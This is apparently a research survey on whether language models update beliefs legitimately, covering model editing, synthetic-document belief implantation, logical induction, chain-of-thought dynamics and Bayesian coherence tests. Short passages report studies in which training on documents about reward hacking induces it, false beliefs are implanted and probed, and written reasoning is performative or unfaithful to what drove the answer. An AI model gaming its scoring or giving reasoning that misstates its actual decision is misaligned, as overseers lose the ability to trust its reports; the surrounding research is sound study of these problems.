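The argument is convincing for direct edits, but it leaves out text supplied in context. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from being told things, and giving a model a document or a message is a way of telling it something. Reading the text doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't the kind of external modification they describe. It also changes the model's credence by their own measure, since the balance between assent and dissent can shift when the supplier's email comes before the question of whether the shipment will be late.

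A model can draw reasonable conclusions from an email even if reading it doesn't change the model itself and the email is gone by the next session, just as a person can draw reasonable conclusions from a conversation they forget overnight. A stronger objection to counting the email as evidence is that testimony gives people evidence because they can check some of it against what they see, while a model with only text can compare reports only with other reports.

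A language model with working tools can get evidence about the world. If it looks up a shipment on the carrier's website, the text it gets back depends on where the shipment is. If the model predicted that the shipment had left the depot, the lookup can show that it was wrong. A thermometer reading or the output of a program it has just run can correct a prediction in the same way. Tool results can be false, but they can still be evidence, just as perceptions can.

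When Hofweber and colleagues ask whether models have beliefs, they allow that a camera could make a model's internal states responsive to the truth, much as our senses do for us. But when they discuss updating, they say that evidence will be hard to make sense of until it is clearer how such a connection would work. It isn't obvious why a camera could be enough for belief but not for evidence.

A language model's connection to the world affects what can serve as evidence for it. The same model can receive a live picture of a port from a camera, or an old photograph that a user uploaded with a misleading caption. The weights are identical both times, and the images may be too. So whether an image is evidence for a claim about the port today depends on the system around the model and on what the model can determine about where the image came from. The view that updating norms don't apply to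 language models is plausible for a model considered in isolation, but hard to maintain for one with a reliable camera or search tool.

### Model editing as belief revision

Researchers who edit models often treat editing as belief revision, in which the model should accept the new fact and adjust its other beliefs to fit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with this approach, three of which concern what an edit would have to change.

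On one view, a model trained on text by many people simulates those people and has no opinions of its own. A typical edit, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes without a speaker, a source or a conversation, so it's unclear whether it should change the model's own view or its picture of some kind of author. If the new fact doesn't appear in another context, the model may be simulating someone else there. On another view, models are like databases, and any contradictions are the fault of the people who maintain them. Fine-tuning for truthfulness encourages a model to have one consistent view, but nobody knows how well this works.

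Without a source, it is also unclear whether the model should accept the claim. Developers want their own corrections to take effect but don't want every user to be able to change the model's beliefs.

A standard model edit uses a few small training steps to raise the probability of a chosen answer, such as "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's latest album is". Some setting of the weights may exist at which the model believes this and has revised its related beliefs sensibly, but there is little reason to expect those few steps to reach it. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and fine-tuning on human ratings uses a fixed set of labels, so neither requires a model to learn how to take in new information.

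Hase and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from the kinds of data that had helped them predict later data. This suggests that training can produce something like trust in reliable sources, although standard edits may not make use of it.

A model could express 80% confidence that an album is "Cowboy Carter" by giving the name a probability of 0.80, or by always answering "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure". If an editor wants to raise the confidence to 95%, changing the probability of the name may leave the verbal hedge as it was. Training the model always to give the name followed by "I am 95% sure" raises the probability of the name to 1. An edit can therefore change one measure and leave the other wrong, and nobody knows which one reflects the model's credence.

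An edit also doesn't come with a likelihood ratio, so someone has to decide how much evidence it stands for to work out what the model should believe afterwards. Hase and colleagues made this choice in an experiment with a small language model, which they trained on artificial sentences about real people and places, with built-in links between facts. For instance, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, counting each sentence as one observation. After editing a new fact into the language model, they gave the Bayesian model the same fact, weighted either as 1,000 observations or as just enough to bring the fact's probability to 0.95.

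The Bayesian model then updates the person's occupation by averaging over the places where they might have studied:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

Suppose 40% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 2% at another. If an edit raises a model's credence that someone went to the first university to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the second, its credence that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.38.

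The edited language model gave the new answer to the edited question essentially every time. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. It often did not even assign a high probability to the statement that the edited sentence was true.

The model had only 83 million parameters and was already incoherent before the edits, because it had never properly learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. A larger model might do better. Still, a model's repeating an edited sentence is very weak evidence that it has revised its beliefs.

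### Whether implanted beliefs behave like learned ones

Training on varied documents spreads a belief much further than a narrow edit does. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it had with varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Variety seems to connect a new claim to the rest of what a model knows.

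Other studies have found effects beyond the sentences used in training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about a model's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents gave no examples of this behaviour, but training on them could make it more or less common. The researchers call these results preliminary.

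Implanted beliefs most resemble learned ones when they are plausible. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it could identify the error, which most people who believed the law would not do.

Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge and applied to the models' internal activity, classified most of the false claims as true in both the prompted and the trained models, so they didn't distinguish the beliefs that survived a challenge from those that didn't.

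A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false from true, checking each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that. Where a probe found a difference, this does not necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

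### Training as inference from data

The opposing view is that training is itself a kind of inference. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training on it gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant would respond that way, and less to the others.

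If this is right, a change made by training is a legitimate update if it depends on the evidence in the right way, even though it is imposed on the model from outside. Light also changes a person's brain without their consent, and the resulting beliefs can be perfectly reasonable.

Some results fit the inference view. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical fine-tuning but came out with different values, because they had earlier trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. Two Bayesians with different priors can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence, but so can any learning process whose outcome depends on where it starts. Slocum and colleagues found more specific support. The probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully they could implant it, and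 the least plausible claims needed more documents, as a Bayesian would expect.

Other results don't match how a careful reader would weigh evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing, and this made no clear difference to belief. A careful reader would normally give more weight to a claim from a well-known institution than to the same claim from an unnamed source. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests.

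Repeating the same documents in training is another problem. When the researchers restricted training to a very small change in the weights, one pass through the documents implanted beliefs poorly, but ten passes implanted them well. That looks like double counting, since the later passes contained no new information. A defender could reply that training only approximates inference and may need several passes to reach the conclusion the documents support. Statistical software often goes over the same data many times for this reason. If so, belief should level off at the strength the documents justify, however long training continues, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

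Even if training is a form of inference, the model may be inferring something other than whether the claims it is trained on are true. Training a model to answer a baking question with "450°F" favours every hypothesis under which the Assistant gives that answer, including that the Assistant is mistaken or following orders. Training it on synthetic documents favours the hypothesis that such documents are common. To infer anything about baking from the documents, the model would have to judge whether they are reliable. Its beliefs don't depend on who wrote them, which suggests that it often doesn't make that judgement.

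## Whether reasoning alone can justify a change of belief

Suppose a language model has to say at once whether 4,837 × 6,219 is greater than 30 million. A credence of about 0.5 is sensible, because rounding gives 5,000 × 6,000, which is exactly 30 million. The model then multiplies 4,837 by 6,000, by 200 and by 19 in its chain of thought, and adds the results:

$$29{,}022{,}000 + 967{,}400 + 91{,}903 = 30{,}081{,}303$$

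If the model gets 98% of such multiplications right, its credence should now be at least 0.98. This update looks as legitimate as any other, even though the model has read no document and run no search, and the usual theory of probability doesn't allow it.

### Logical omniscience

If one claim implies another, the rules of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show why this is awkward for mathematics. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any claim implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian would then have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

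Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A reasoner that meets it already has credence 1 that the product is greater than 30 million, so doing the calculation doesn't change its credence. A reasoner with credence 0.5 is incoherent before it does the calculation, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to correct that.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish between empirical and logical uncertainty. If we know a computer's program, we may still be unsure of its output because we didn't see the input (empirical uncertainty) or because we haven't worked out what the program does with it (logical uncertainty). Thinking can reveal what the program computes, but not an input that depended on an unseen coin toss.

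An outside observer could reasonably treat the model's calculation as a reading from an instrument. If the model's calculations give the right verdict 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.02, or 49, and the credence that 4,837 × 6,219 is greater than 30 million rises from 0.5 to 0.98. But the model itself can only start at 0.5 by giving half its credence to an impossible situation, in which the product is not greater than 30 million.

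The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. A chess player's estimate of their chances changes in this way as they analyse a position, even though they could see all the pieces from the start.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory of personal probability in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the rule about implication applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. The model may therefore hold a credence of 0.5 in the claim about the product before it does the calculation but not after. This explains why the model may change its mind, but not what its credence should be beforehand. A model that started at 0.01 for no reason would also satisfy the rule.

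### Logical induction

Logical induction is an attempt to fill this gap, and it starts from an old argument about betting. Someone with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that someone else doesn't can make a Dutch book against them too. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers with limited computing power.

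"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices each day are the reasoner's credences, and a slow deductive process adds to a list of proven sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling each day in response to the prices so far. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, and it counts as efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

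On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that is logically consistent with the sentences proven so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the statement is proved, the trader could lose everything it has paid. After that, each new share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader can therefore make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, which means the reasoner fails the criterion.

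Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some computable procedure meets the criterion. Its credences converge and are coherent in the limit. It also learns patterns in statements before the deductive process proves them. If nobody has an efficient way to predict distant digits of π, for example, its credence that a given distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

This puts some constraint on a reasoner's credences before it does a calculation. A reasoner that habitually gave 0.5 to claims like "4,837 × 6,219 is greater than 10 million" would lose money to a trader that simply rounded the numbers. A habit of giving 0.5 to close cases is defensible if no method that takes little computation does better.

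Another of their theorems is that the reasoner's current credence comes to match the expected value of its later credence. More thinking can still change the credence a lot. But if the reasoner can predict that thinking will make it more confident on average, it should be more confident now.

The procedure is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "ultimately impractical". It also has no way to choose what to think about. The criterion is hard to use for evaluating a language model, because it concerns an infinite series of credences. A trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad prices, so a reasoner could meet the criterion and still go from 0.5 to 0.01 after correctly calculating our product. Logical induction shows that thinking can affect credence in a principled way, but we can't use it to check whether a particular chain of thought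 did.

### Choosing a word and observing it

If a model treats its own chain of thought as if someone else had written it, it can become more confident for no reason.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) demonstrates this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's games learns that the expert opens box 1 half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

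If the model watches the expert open box 1, it should become certain that the prize is there:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{expert opens 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

Now suppose that the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It samples "box 1" from its learned probabilities. If it treats this choice as an observation, it will again be certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. But its choice had the same probability wherever the prize was:

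$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{model chooses 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which in causal theory means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. In Bayes' rule, the choice then gets a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the model's beliefs. What happens afterwards is still evidence, so if the model opens the box and finds a frog, it learns where the prize is.

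A model could make the same mistake with the late shipment. After the supplier's email, its credence that the shipment will be late is 0.43. Suppose that, while reasoning, it happens to write "the shipment is running late". If people who write such sentences usually know the shipment's status, the sentence might have a likelihood ratio of 9 in human text. A model that applied this ratio to its own sentence would go from 0.43 to 0.87 without learning anything about the shipment.

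This error may not show up in an average over many runs. In the game, the model's credence that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1 in half of the runs and falls to 0 in the other half, so the average stays at 0.5. Each change is unjustified, even though nobody could have predicted its direction.

The multiplication differs from the sentence about the shipment because the two numbers are in the context and determine the answer. If the model calculates reliably, different numbers would have produced a different answer, but the sentence was equally likely to appear whether or not the shipment was late. Ortega and colleagues show that observing an action and choosing it lead to the same predictions if the model can already see the fact that the expert's action would have revealed.

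This argument is mathematical, so it doesn't establish how often language models delude themselves. Smolin and Wilder found that credences vary with the stretch of reasoning a model happens to write. That is compatible with self-delusion, but also with some stretches containing a good point that others lack.

### Deriving, recalling, correcting and repeating

Deriving a consequence can justify an update because the conclusion rests on information the model already had. The size of the justified update depends on how reliable the derivation is. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain has about an 82% chance of being right. A model that based its confidence on the last step alone would be overconfident.

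In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues treat the correctness of each step in a chain of reasoning as a hidden variable and infer it from the whole chain, so a probable error early on lowers confidence in everything after it. They report that, on two sets of maths problems, this method reduced calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 76% compared with the best simpler method. It also improved accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when the model could write twice as much text.

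Recalling stored information is harder to assess. Suppose the supplier is in China and the shipment is due in the week of the Lunar New Year. A model answering immediately might not account for the holiday, but while reasoning it might write that many factories there close that week. That is a good reason to raise the probability of a delay. An ideal Bayesian would already have used this fact, but the model's first answer may not have reflected it.

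This can go wrong in two ways. If the first answer did take the holiday into account, raising the credence again counts it twice. The model might also invent the memory. "This carrier is often late" could come from thousands of reviews in the training data, or it could be a plausible guess, which is no better than the choice of a box. The wording would be the same in both cases, so a recollection supports an update only to the extent that the model is more likely to produce it if it is true than if it is false.

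Finding an error can justify an update in either direction. Suppose the model writes 96,740 instead of 967,400 and gets a total of 29,210,643. Its credence that the product is greater than 30 million would drop to nearly 0. It then finds that 4,800 × 6,200 is 29,760,000. Both of these factors are smaller than the originals, so the total must be wrong. The model should now disregard the bad calculation and return to a credence somewhere near 0.5 until it has redone the calculation. It shouldn't go straight to 1, because an error in an argument against a claim doesn't prove the claim.

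Repeating a conclusion does not justify an update. Once the model has written 30,081,303, copying the number into a summary has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the forwarded email did. Redoing the multiplication by another method and getting the same total can add support, because if the first total were wrong, the second would probably be different.

### Experiments on credence during a chain of thought

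Researchers can find out when the credence changes by interrupting a model's reasoning and making it answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, with three Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved maths problems, wrote search queries and chose software tools.

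The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, changed its answer during reasoning in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question, but it reduced accuracy by 2%.

These results don't show that reasoning rarely changes credence, because for multiple-choice questions Datta and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability. A model that went from 0.55 to 0.99 on the same option would count as not changing its answer, although such a large update might be entirely justified. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking the probability of the final answer after each step.

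The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the beginning of their reasoning. They made the models answer before they had finished reasoning, trained probes on the models' internal activity, and had another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning text and report whether it pointed to an answer yet.

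On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor took much longer to become accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

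They call reasoning performative if the model keeps writing as though it were undecided when its internal activity already indicates a confident answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the beginning. The text looked like an update, but there was hardly any update to justify.

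Even when a probe predicts the final answer, the model may not have settled on it, since the probe might be using clues that the model doesn't use. The forced answers reduce this worry because they come from the model itself. Other ways of reading a model's internal activity are similarly uncertain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared two methods for judging whether a model had committed to an answer, and they agreed on only about three-quarters of the steps.

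Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the text appears to change course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout. These responses had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. So a written change of mind is some evidence of real uncertainty, though it also occurs when there is no uncertainty.

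In one response, the model was leaning towards the correct answer for Python 2. It then identified the question as being about Python 3, and its text and the probe's reading changed at about the same time. This looks like a legitimate correction. Across the whole experiment, however, neither consistently changed first. For DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions, written reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the probe's reading, while for GPT-OSS the text tended to change first. The pattern also depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two changes.

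In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from selected points in a model's reasoning, let each one finish instead of interrupting it, and counted the final answers. They tested 16 models on four sets of maths and science questions.

Sampling continuations measures something different from forcing an answer. A model that can't judge the product in our example without calculating it, but calculates it correctly 98% of the time, would have a credence of about 0.5 if forced to answer at the start. The sampled continuations would already give 0.98, because they include the calculation. The same reasoning would therefore count as a large update if the prior is measured by forcing an answer, and as almost no update if it is measured by sampling.

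The study distinguishes "rescues", in which the right answer takes the lead by the end, from "escapes", in which it starts in the lead and loses it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of these patterns. A good update in forecasting can move away from what turns out to be true, but a valid derivation from true premises can't. An escape on a maths problem therefore means that something went wrong in the reasoning or in how the model used it.

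One source of error is the model's opinion before it starts to reason. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this opinion from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer when it answered without reasoning first. They found that it influenced both the reasoning the model wrote and the answer it drew from that reasoning. If a model leans towards "yes" and therefore writes mostly arguments for "yes", taking those arguments at face value counts the original lean twice.

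### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

Forcing a model to answer before and after a sentence tests the sentence's causal effect, since nothing else in the context differs. Answers to the science questions improved gradually, which suggests that the models needed the text they wrote. On many recall questions, the models could give their final answer without it.

But a sentence can affect an answer without its content mattering. Writing more text gives the model more computation, and Kim and Kang found that the preceding text can change an answer's probability. A more specific test is to edit the reasoning, for example by replacing 967,400 with 96,740 in the multiplication, and see whether the model's answer changes to 29,210,643. Datta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which editing or shortening a model's reasoning had little effect on its accuracy.

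If editing the written number changes the total, that number is causing the answer. That doesn't make the update legitimate, because the model accepted a false number without checking it. A model that spots the planted mistake is reasoning better, even though its answer depends less on what is written.

Written arguments can also be a poor guide to why a model answered as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments had to be wrong. If a model does this systematically, its answers probably depend on something other than the sizes of X and Y.

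An update can be legitimate even if the written reasoning didn't cause it. A person may see the answer to a sum at once and write out the working for someone else. Likewise, a model may do a reliable calculation internally before it writes anything. The written steps can then show that the answer is right, but they aren't evidence of how the model reached it.

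## Agreement with Bayes' rule as a test of an update

When a model receives new evidence, Bayes' rule provides a definite test of the update. An evaluator asks the model for its prior probability that a claim is true, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. On this proposal, the update is legitimate if the model's posterior equals the one Bayes' rule gives for those three numbers. The rule can't assess a change of mind that comes from doing a multiplication, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the model already knows every logical and mathematical truth.

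If a model gives a shipment a 20% chance of being late, and believes that emails like the supplier's precede 60% of late shipments and 20% of punctual ones, its probability of lateness after reading the email should be 3/7, or about 43%. Another model with the same prior might believe that such emails precede 90% of late shipments and 10% of punctual ones, in which case its posterior should be about 69%. Both models pass the test if they reach these posteriors, although at most one of them is right about how often suppliers send such emails. The test only checks a model's posterior against its own prior and likelihoods, so it works even for questions whose answers nobody knows.

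### Two arguments for conditioning on the evidence

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended Bayesian updating in 2006 with an argument from accuracy. Imagine someone who has not yet checked their email and is deciding what credence x to adopt if the supplier's message is there. By their own numbers, there is a 12% chance that the email arrives and the shipment is late, and a 16% chance that the email arrives and the shipment is on time. In those two cases, the plan contributes this much to their expected Brier score:

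$$0.12(1-x)^2 + 0.16x^2$$

The sum is smallest when x is 0.12/0.28, or 3/7, which is the Bayesian posterior. It is 0.083 for a plan to stay at 0.20, 0.077 for a plan to jump to 0.60, and 0.069 for a plan to move to 3/7. Greaves and Wallace proved the general result for every measure of accuracy that, like the Brier score, gives any set of coherent credences a better expected score than every alternative when those credences are used to calculate the expectation.

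The proof assumes that the person knows in advance which pieces of evidence could arrive, and that they will learn exactly one of them and nothing else. A language model could rarely have listed the messages a user might send. If a user pastes in only the emails that suggest trouble, the model has also learned that the user chose those emails, and the selection may make them much weaker evidence. The calculation also uses the person's own prior and likelihoods, so someone whose prior and likelihoods are foolish will still expect the resulting posterior to be accurate.

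The second argument is about betting. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose someone's probabilities imply a 3/7 chance that the shipment is late if the email arrives, but they plan to raise it to 0.60 when it does. A bookmaker who knows this pays them 43 cents for a ticket that obliges them to pay $1 if the shipment is late. The bet is cancelled if no email comes. If the email comes, the bookmaker sells them an identical ticket for 60 cents. The two tickets cancel out, and the person has lost 17 cents.

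A side bet turns this into a certain loss. Before checking their email, the person pays 2.8 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if the email arrives. That is a fair price given their credence of 0.28 that it will. They now lose about 10 cents if the email arrives and 2.8 cents if it doesn't.

This argument assumes a person who accepts every bet that looks fair and a bookmaker who knows that person's plans. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker could in the same way exploit a married couple who disagree with each other, and that this doesn't make either spouse irrational. A loss from bets made at two different times shows irrationality only if a person's earlier and later credences ought to agree, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The accuracy argument suits language models better, since they have no money to lose but their users want accurate answers.

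### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) applied the test to pre-trained models without fine-tuning. They used GPT-4o to write a dataset with ten categories, each with at least five competing classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. In the shipment example, "late" and "on time" would be two classes, and the email would be a piece of evidence.

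For each combination, they recorded three probabilities, using a separate instance of the model for each. The prior was the probability of the words naming the class, given the history. The posterior was the probability of the same words once the evidence was in the context. The likelihood was the probability of the words of the evidence once the class was in the context. For classes c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, leaving out the history, they then compared

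$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Bayes' rule makes these equal. Working with pairs of classes avoids having to list every class the evidence might point to. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two quantities over 6,460 combinations. The results for a small and a large model in each family were:

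| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

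Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. But even the best model in the table updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

A correlation also does not measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that made exactly half of every required change in log odds would have a perfect BCC of 1 and would still fail the test. The gradient in the table is the slope of observed updates against expected ones. It should be 1, and for every model it was well below that. At a gradient of 0.48, an email with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, so a credence of 0.20 rises to 0.30 instead of 0.43.

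Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-updated, but they suspect it is related to the evidence texts being far less probable than the class names. Noise may also be a cause, since the probability of an exact sentence depends on its style as well as its content. Random error in the expected updates would flatten the slope even for a perfect Bayesian, so the slopes are weak evidence that the models really updated too little.

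These models were also small. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years on a game of twenty questions and on an artificial protein problem whose posterior can be computed exactly. Without reasoning, the models were often inconsistent with their own probabilities and did not reliably find the exact answer.

The same study found that beliefs collected in different conversations often broke basic rules of probability, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. In a single conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and calculate a posterior to match. Coherence within one conversation is therefore evidence that the model can follow Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence that it would have reached the same posterior without first being asked for the other numbers.

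Coherence can also decline during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the BCC in games with several rounds. In early rounds, beliefs inferred from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did, but updating got worse as the games went on. A model that passes the test on one email may therefore fail it after reading several more.

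### When incoherent updates work better

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Apple, compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. It measured the "information processing gap", which is how far an update deviates from the one Bayes' rule gives. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation did.

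Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. Suppose a model believes that the supplier's email precedes 90% of late shipments and 5% of punctual ones, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so Bayes' rule raises its probability of a late shipment from 0.20 to 0.82. If the model instead followed a crude rule of never moving more than 0.20 on one email, it would reach 0.40. That update is incoherent with the model's own beliefs, but it is much closer to the correct 0.43.

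A defender of the criterion can reply that the model's likelihoods are wrong, and that the habit helps only because one error partly cancels another. If the model has reason to think it overrates such emails, it should lower its likelihood ratio, which would make a posterior near 0.40 coherent too. That seems right for an ideal reasoner. But a model may have learned to be cautious without being able to state better likelihoods when asked, and its users are still better off with 0.40 than with 0.82.

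In 1988, the economist Arnold Zellner treated updating as information processing and showed that Bayes' rule conserves information, meaning that the output contains exactly as much as the prior and the likelihood supplied. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) adds that Bayes' rule is the unique answer only because of how Zellner chose to measure information. A model that loses information in his sense disagrees with the prior and the likelihood, but it can still get closer to the truth.

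### The α-law

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, propose a formula for how models revise their probabilities. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability for each candidate answer to a question, presented the result of a check on the answers, and asked again. They then fitted

$$\log q_1(i) = \alpha\,[\log q_0(i) + \log b(i)] + c$$

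Here q₀(i) and q₁(i) are the probabilities of answer i before and after the check, b(i) is the strength of the evidence for it, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If α is 1, this is Bayes' rule with b as the likelihood. A larger α exaggerates the differences between answers, and a smaller α reduces them. The average α was 1.163, which Farmer and colleagues call near-Bayesian.

They also prove that repeated revision settles down only if α is below 1. This seems to imply that a stable reasoner must depart from Bayes' rule. With two possible answers, write L for the log odds and λ for the log likelihood ratio. Each round of revision gives

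$$L_{t+1} = \alpha(L_t + \lambda)$$

The proof uses the same λ in every round, which amounts to counting the supplier's email again each time. With α equal to 1, the odds triple every round and the credence approaches certainty. A Bayesian would count the email only once, so their credence would stay at 0.43. If each round brought a new, independent email of the same strength, approaching certainty would be correct. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't need an exponent below 1 to be stable.

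An exponent below 1 does depart from Bayes' rule. When α is less than 1, the log odds approach

$$L^{*} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\alpha}$$

and the prior does not appear in this formula. With α at 0.75 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the credence ends at about 0.96 whether it started at 0.01 or 0.99. Opinions also fade without any contrary evidence. If the evidence is uninformative, a credence of 0.80 drops to 0.74 after one round and keeps drifting towards 0.50.

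*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates jurors and judges with David Grether's model of human judgement, which has separate exponents for the prior and the likelihood. Lowering only the likelihood exponent makes an update more cautious about evidence of doubtful strength, and statisticians sometimes do this deliberately when they distrust their model. The α-law also shrinks the prior, which doubts about new evidence don't justify. Farmer and colleagues tried separate exponents but couldn't estimate them reliably when a model's initial probabilities were nearly equal.

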